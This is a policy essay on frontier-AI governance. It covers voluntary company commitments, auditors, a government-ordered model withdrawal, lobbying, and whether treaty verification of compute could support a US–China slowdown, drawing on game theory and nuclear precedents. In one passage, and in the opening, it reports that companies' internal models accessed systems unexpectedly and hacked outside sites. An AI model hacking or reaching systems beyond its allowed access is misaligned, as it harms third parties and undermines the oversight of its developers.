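The controls are a response to the summer's incidents. The White House said the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

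It will be easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but much harder to judge the audit. The standards are internal, so six companies could adopt six different minimums. The companies choose and pay the auditors, who have no deadline for finishing. The Accord does not require a company to delay a model that an auditor considers unsafe.

The administration presents this as a deliberate choice. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Voluntary measures are faster, since the companies will have auditors within about three months, while Congress has yet to pass a law. Basu (2026) was less impressed in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summing up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

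In 2023, companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies on public evidence of compliance. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was about half the available points. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, for which eleven scored zero. Some had probably done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, but promises that outsiders cannot check are of limited use to other countries.

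Breaking a public promise can carry legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a false promise to consumers as deception, and in 2011 Google settled the agency's charge that the company had broken its own privacy promises. A company can avoid most of this risk by announcing that it has changed its policy.

### Have outside evaluators moved in?

After Amodei called in September for outside evaluators inside frontier companies, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit them. As of early December, there appears to be no public record of such a team working at either company. The evaluators may have started privately, or the companies may still be negotiating access and confidentiality. Twelve weeks is a short time to arrange for outsiders to see some of a company's most valuable secrets, but Altman had said there was no need to wait for legislation.

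The auditors required by the Accord might eventually do a similar job, but a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that reads documents and interviews staff a few times a year. Evaluators working inside the company could notice problems that nobody had written down, and only an arrangement like that would keep the September promise.

For outside evaluators, independence matters as much as access. METR evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025 and saw some of the model's reasoning, which developers usually keep private. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report before publication. Companies can reasonably ask evaluators to remove trade secrets, but if evaluators need permission to publish bad news, readers can't tell whether a favourable report is complete. An embedded team would need the right to report to someone outside the company,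 and so far neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a legal duty to grant that right.

### A model withdrawn by order

The US government has much stronger powers than the Accord suggests. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's CAISI evaluate new models before release. The reviews include cybersecurity, misuse and national security, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

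On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article describes this as a de facto licensing system, regardless of what the executive order said.

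Export controls can have this effect because they apply to technology as well as goods. The government can require a licence before a company gives foreigners access to a particular technology, even inside the United States. Frontier companies have customers in many countries and employ many foreign citizens, so they would find it very hard to run a model that no foreigner could use.

The withdrawal shows that a state can stop a frontier company quickly, without a treaty or a new law. That answers one common doubt about whether governments could enforce AI limits against such powerful companies. If the United States ever promised China to keep a certain kind of model off the market, it would already have one way to keep that promise. But the order, like the chip controls, created no duty to China or anyone else. It also affected models that Anthropic had finished training, so a limit on training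 would need a different power.

Export control is also a poor model for fair rules. The 2018 export control law exempts most decisions from the usual requirements for public notice and court review, so a company has few ways to challenge an order. Officials could use this power against a company they disliked, and its competitors could not easily tell how to avoid the same treatment. A published threshold and a right of appeal would make the power more acceptable to companies and easier for another country to rely on.

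### What the firms lobby for

Four months after the withdrawal, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

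The leaked bill was also weaker than Amodei's public proposal in June, which would have let the government block any model that failed a test. The "imminent" requirement would be particularly hard to meet. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might be dangerous for months before anyone used it that way, and officials might struggle to prove that a catastrophe was close.

Involving a court is defensible. The June order had just shown how much damage officials can do to a company without having to justify themselves to a judge, and a narrower bill might be more likely to pass. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Still, one would expect a company that describes the danger as Amodei does to ask for a power that officials could use before the danger was imminent.

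Anthropic's record on state laws is mixed for a similar reason. In 2025 it opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation and supported California's law on frontier developers, but it has long said that a strong federal standard could replace state rules. These positions are consistent if the federal standard is strong, and critics of the leaked bill disputed that its standard was.

OpenAI asked the Trump administration in March 2025 for relief from state AI laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. It said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. In Europe, Mistral joined other large companies in July 2025 in asking for a two-year delay to major parts of the AI Act, arguing that the rules were unclear and overlapping. Mistral signed the Code of Practice the same month, which shows that it was willing to comply with the Act,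 though it would have preferred to do so later.

The companies' spending on lobbying has grown quickly. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to a little over $3 million in the same period. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though on many subjects besides AI. Disclosure forms list the bills and topics lobbyists discussed but usually not what they asked for, so the totals show only how much access each company wanted.

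Election spending is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who favour light national rules over state regulation. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's frontier AI safety law. Meta set up its own groups to influence state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

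These donors all say they want national rules, but they disagree about how strict the rules should be. Brockman's donation is evidence against the view that OpenAI's leaders want binding duties soon, even though Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety standards in September. OpenAI can answer that the donation was not the company's. Anthropic's donation fits its public position better, but the company would also benefit if Congress wrote rules that it could meet more easily than its competitors could.

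## Would reliable verification change the answers?

A government can refuse a limit on frontier AI because it expects the other side to cheat, or because it doesn't want the limit. Reliable verification would address only the fear of cheating. Officials and company leaders have given both reasons, so verification would change some of their positions much more than others.

### Fear of cheating and dislike of limits

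Dario Amodei reportedly said in February 2026 that he would back a mutual slowdown if each side could verify it. Anthropic has taken a similar position. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes the company's wish for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. The think tank adds that Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training of new models in July, after their internal models had hacked outside sites, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. A company can evidently pause for a while without a treaty, but verification would help with longer pauses, which a company might not sustain while its rivals kept training.

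Trump objects mostly to the limits themselves. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a set of forecasts by fellows of the think tank CEPA, reports that he brushed aside calls to slow AI and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he resisted curbs at the White House summit, while Xi urged safeguards. Better verification would not persuade a president who thinks the danger is exaggerated. He does not seem to oppose verification itself, since he had proposed an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons.

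China's demand for an equal right to develop AI is partly an objection to limits themselves, because even a perfectly verified freeze would leave Chinese companies behind. Amodei rejected a pause in November both because he thought it was infeasible and because he did not want one. Verification might resolve the first objection but would not resolve the second.

### A two-state example

An invented example shows how much verification is enough. Two states each choose whether to hold back frontier development or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to the state making the choice.

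| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Without an agreement, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and receive a payoff of 1, although each would receive 3 if both held back.

Now suppose they agree to hold back, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*. A state that cheats unnoticed gets 4. If the inspectors catch it, both states race and it gets 1. On average, cheating pays:

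4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*

Honest restraint has a payoff of 3, so cheating has a lower expected payoff when *p*, the chance that inspectors detect it, is more than 1/3. Inspectors could therefore miss more than half of all cheating and still deter it.

The leading state may value mutual restraint at only 2, because it gives up part of its lead. Its expected payoff from cheating is still 4 − 3*p*, so *p* must be more than 2/3 to deter it. Inspectors who caught half of all cheating would therefore deter the follower but not the leader. China would then have good reason to demand closer inspection of American laboratories than it accepted in its own, and it would be hard to persuade Washington to agree.

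If a state that races alone might lose control of its own AI, racing alone may be worth only 2, less than the 3 each state gets when both hold back. Neither state would then gain by cheating, even without inspectors. But each still fears being left behind with 0 if the other races out of ignorance or suspicion. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, holding back pays 3*q* and racing pays 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so it should hold back only when *q* is more than 1/2. Political scientists call this an assurance problem. Visits, shared test results and a working hotline might solve it, because each side needs reassurance more than deterrence.

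Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project has published a plan for a US–China deal, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that AI will be much more dangerous to the country that owns it than nuclear weapons are, because people control their warheads far better than their AI systems. If both governments came to agree with him, they would need much less verification than they would now.

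Finally, a leader that is confident of winning may prefer the race to an agreement. If it values mutual racing at 2.5 and mutual restraint at 2, it would refuse the agreement even if inspectors caught every violation.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that inspectors catch a cheating state before it gains a head start, but in practice they might catch it too late. If the state keeps enough of its lead that the race is worth 2 to it instead of 1, the expected payoff from cheating is 4 − 2*p*, and *p* must be more than 1/2 to deter cheating. If the head start is decisive, catching the state afterwards makes no difference.

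Inspectors can also accuse an honest state of cheating. If false alarms wrecked one honest agreement in ten, the average payoff from restraint would fall from 3 to 2.8, and *p* would have to be more than 0.4. There are also more than two players, since a company might cheat without its government's knowledge and a third country might catch up while the two leaders held back. States that deal with each other for decades have more to lose from cheating than the example allows. No leader knows the real payoffs, because they depend on how dangerous AI is, which people disagree about.

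The biggest omission is an explanation of what determines *p*. *p* depends on what the agreement limits and how far inspectors can intrude, both of which are for the drafters to decide.

### The most detailed draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a complete treaty with commentary. They work at the research institute MIRI and admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. The United States and China would lead a coalition and accept the same limits as everyone else:

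- *Training.* Each state would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could see the code and data.
- *Existing models.* People could keep using models trained before the treaty, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.
- *Chips.* Within 120 days, each state would declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a Nvidia chip that serves as the unit of measurement. Inspectors would monitor these clusters continuously, and any chips they could not adequately check would have to be switched off.
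- *Production.* Officials would track new AI chips from the factory to a declared site. A factory that nobody could monitor would have to stop making them.
- *Research.* States would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on more efficient AI chips.

The training limit is strict at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in Biden's 2023 order. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025. They chose it because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. The 16-chip limit is consistent with the training limits because a cluster of that size, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴.

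An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. These two countries could amend it for every other member, and countries outside it would get no AI chips. Like the NPT, the draft therefore has two classes of state, but its main prohibition binds the more powerful class too.

The consensus rule is a serious weakness because it would let the United States or China veto an inspection of itself. A state that suspects a hidden site in another can request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours, but only if the council agrees. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as their model, allows an inspection to go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence services. Their proposal would also protect people who report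 violations and offer them asylum.

Enforcement would start with requests for an explanation, which a state must provide within five days, followed by sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of a state that was trying to build superintelligence, and the others would agree not to treat this as aggression. That threat might deter a small country. But it is hard to believe that the United States or China, both nuclear-armed, would bomb the other's data centres, so the most likely penalty between them is the one in the example, a return to racing.

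A state could leave on twelve months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its covered chips. This would remove much of the advantage of leaving, but only if someone could make a great power comply.

### Could inspectors find hidden chips?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for checking AI agreements, including this one. They think governments could already track new chips, because only a few companies make the essential parts. They also think inspectors could control chips at declared sites, because inspectors can cut the power if other methods fail. Finding chips that a state has hidden is much harder.

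A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital, and 100 fit in a twelve-metre shipping container. One program that looked for data centres in satellite images found all the sites above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the four below. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides its chips, nobody can rule out a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. They estimate that roughly a million of the world's 20 million or so advanced AI chips have no traceable owner.

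How easily a hidden site could break the treaty depends on the treaty's threshold. Ten thousand H100s, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40 per cent of capacity, would reach 10²⁴ operations in three days but would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶. A very low threshold covers more of the dangerous training, but a state can exceed it with a smaller site in less time.

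States might also hide computing in unusual places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) investigates whether thermal, acoustic or visual surveillance could find clusters on the seabed. It is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

Kokotajlo is more optimistic. In the summary by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. The first checking equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars and add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. But a state might hide a site without being caught. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the research group Epoch AI had used public sources to locate sites holding only 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips. It was looking only for the largest sites,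 though, and intelligence agencies can surely do better.

His other argument, that a slowdown can tolerate more undetected cheating than a freeze, is stronger. His plan only slows development, so open projects would keep improving and would have far more computing power than a secret project using smuggled chips. Under a freeze like the MIRI draft's, the same secret project could pull ahead because everyone else would have stopped.

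### Better algorithms and slow hardware

Even perfect chip-counting would become less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a task that took 10,000 chips would take about 120 four years later, little more than a container's worth. This is why they propose banning research, a step they regret but consider necessary.

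A research ban is harder to check than a limit on chips. The drafters would have officials interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in risky organisations. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. In 2025 they wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much just by running, but by September 2026 Amodei was saying that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Interviews are less useful if AI systems do the research, because a data centre that seems to be serving customers might be running thousands of AI researchers. The drafters warned that delay would create this difficulty.

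Chips that report on their own use would help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those a treaty most needs, including meters on chips and mathematical proofs of what a training run did, are the least mature. It cites an estimate that meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so work begun in 2026 might finish between about 2031 and 2034. Methods that work now depend on honest operators. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it.

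Ansari argues that verification equipment should be required to show when someone has tampered with it, as IAEA seals do, rather than to be unbreakable. The example supports him, since deterrence doesn't require *p* to be close to 1. But meters are practical only while a few companies make the chips, and that may not remain true for much longer than it takes to develop the meters.

### Secrets

Checks that raise *p* usually expose more secrets. Companies would have to show training code to inspectors from a rival country, and armed forces would have to let those inspectors near their data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty could leak sensitive information. It would forbid inspectors to take data away and allow them less physical access at sensitive sites. But a government that wanted to hide a project would put it at a military site with lighter inspection.

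Researchers have suggested three different ways around this. One, fingerprinting, records the traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). The record could later provide evidence of what the site had computed, without the two sides having to trust the same processor. Fingerprinting cannot reveal an undeclared site.

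Kokotajlo would end most secrecy at AI companies by having them publish how they train their models and what their research clusters are doing, while keeping customers' conversations private. This would make inspection much easier. It would also let followers catch up, which he wants, but an American government that values its lead would probably see that as the plan's worst feature, and better verification would not change its mind.

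The third approach is to limit something visible. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post, proposes that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of new data centres they build. Satellites can see data centres and the heat they give off, so inspectors would not need to know what any chip was computing. The cap would be coarse, because companies could still train better models in the data centres they already had. The NPT is also a less reassuring precedent than the post suggests, because its inspections were never meant to limit American or Soviet arsenals.

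### From the Baruch Plan to the NPT

The United States once offered to put its most powerful technology under international control. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for an atomic authority to the UN. OpenAI's 2023 proposal resembles that plan. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

The Soviet Union replied with the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and work out controls later. At the end of the year, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

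Stalin's government disliked foreign inspectors, but better inspection would not have saved the plan, because the Soviet Union would still have had to stop while it was behind, in a system where the United States and its friends had most of the votes. Chinese officials could raise nearly the same objection to an AI freeze that began today.

American policy then changed several times. Congress had already restricted the sharing of nuclear information in August 1946, even with Britain. In 1953 Eisenhower reversed this and offered other countries civil nuclear technology under international inspection. In the early 1960s, Washington promoted a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles that would have included West Germany. The Soviet Union refused any non-proliferation treaty that allowed this. After China tested a bomb in October 1964, American officials worried more about how many countries might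 follow. Lyndon Johnson let the fleet proposal lapse, and by the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had largely agreed on the wording that became Article I of the NPT.

Washington changed its mind because it had come to worry more about new nuclear powers than about disappointing an ally, not because of verification. The resulting treaty came 22 years after Baruch's speech and asked much less of the United States than he had offered, since it let the country keep its weapons. This history offers some hope that today's refusals are not permanent, but a future reversal on AI could equally lead to a treaty that mainly restrains other countries.

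The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union offered three at most. An AI agreement could likewise begin with what is easiest to detect, such as very large data centres. The drawback is that activities left out of an agreement can continue, as underground testing did in both countries for decades.

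### Could Trump and Xi strike a deal?

Most analysts writing before the September 2026 Washington summit expected little. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also cautioned in its headline against counting the two leaders out.

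Kevin Allison, one of the CEPA fellows, predicted a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks at best. The summit went no further, producing a dialogue and an incident channel. Allison argued that the two governments mean different things by "risk", since Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party. His colleague Elly Rostoum saw little interest in cooperating on either side and thought the countries' earlier agreement on hacking was "pretty much gone". After the summit, analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described AI as a shared risk but still expected competition.

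Emily Otto, another CEPA fellow, was more hopeful, because neither country could want an AI that improved itself until nobody could stop it. She thought the United States should lead by example and ban its laboratories from fully automating their research. Kokotajlo would similarly regulate American companies first and then invite China to match the rules, partly because he thinks Chinese progress depends so much on American progress that slowing American work would also slow China's. His team still gives its plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

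The case for a surprise rests largely on Trump. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* compares the opportunity to Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972, and argues that a cap on data centres would be popular with American voters on both left and right. In *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, Averre (2026) quotes Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, as saying that Trump "really hates nuclear weapons" and wanted to be an arms negotiator as early as the 1980s. But he calls advanced AI almost completely good. Averre predicted that Trump would be disappointed if he sought a grand nuclear bargain in Shenzhen, and the declaration Trump signed there limited no weapons.

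Perry World House sees the best prospects in the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons, and has started a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. Both countries' leaders already say that people should control nuclear launches, so neither would object to that limit. The main obstacle would be the secrecy of nuclear command software.
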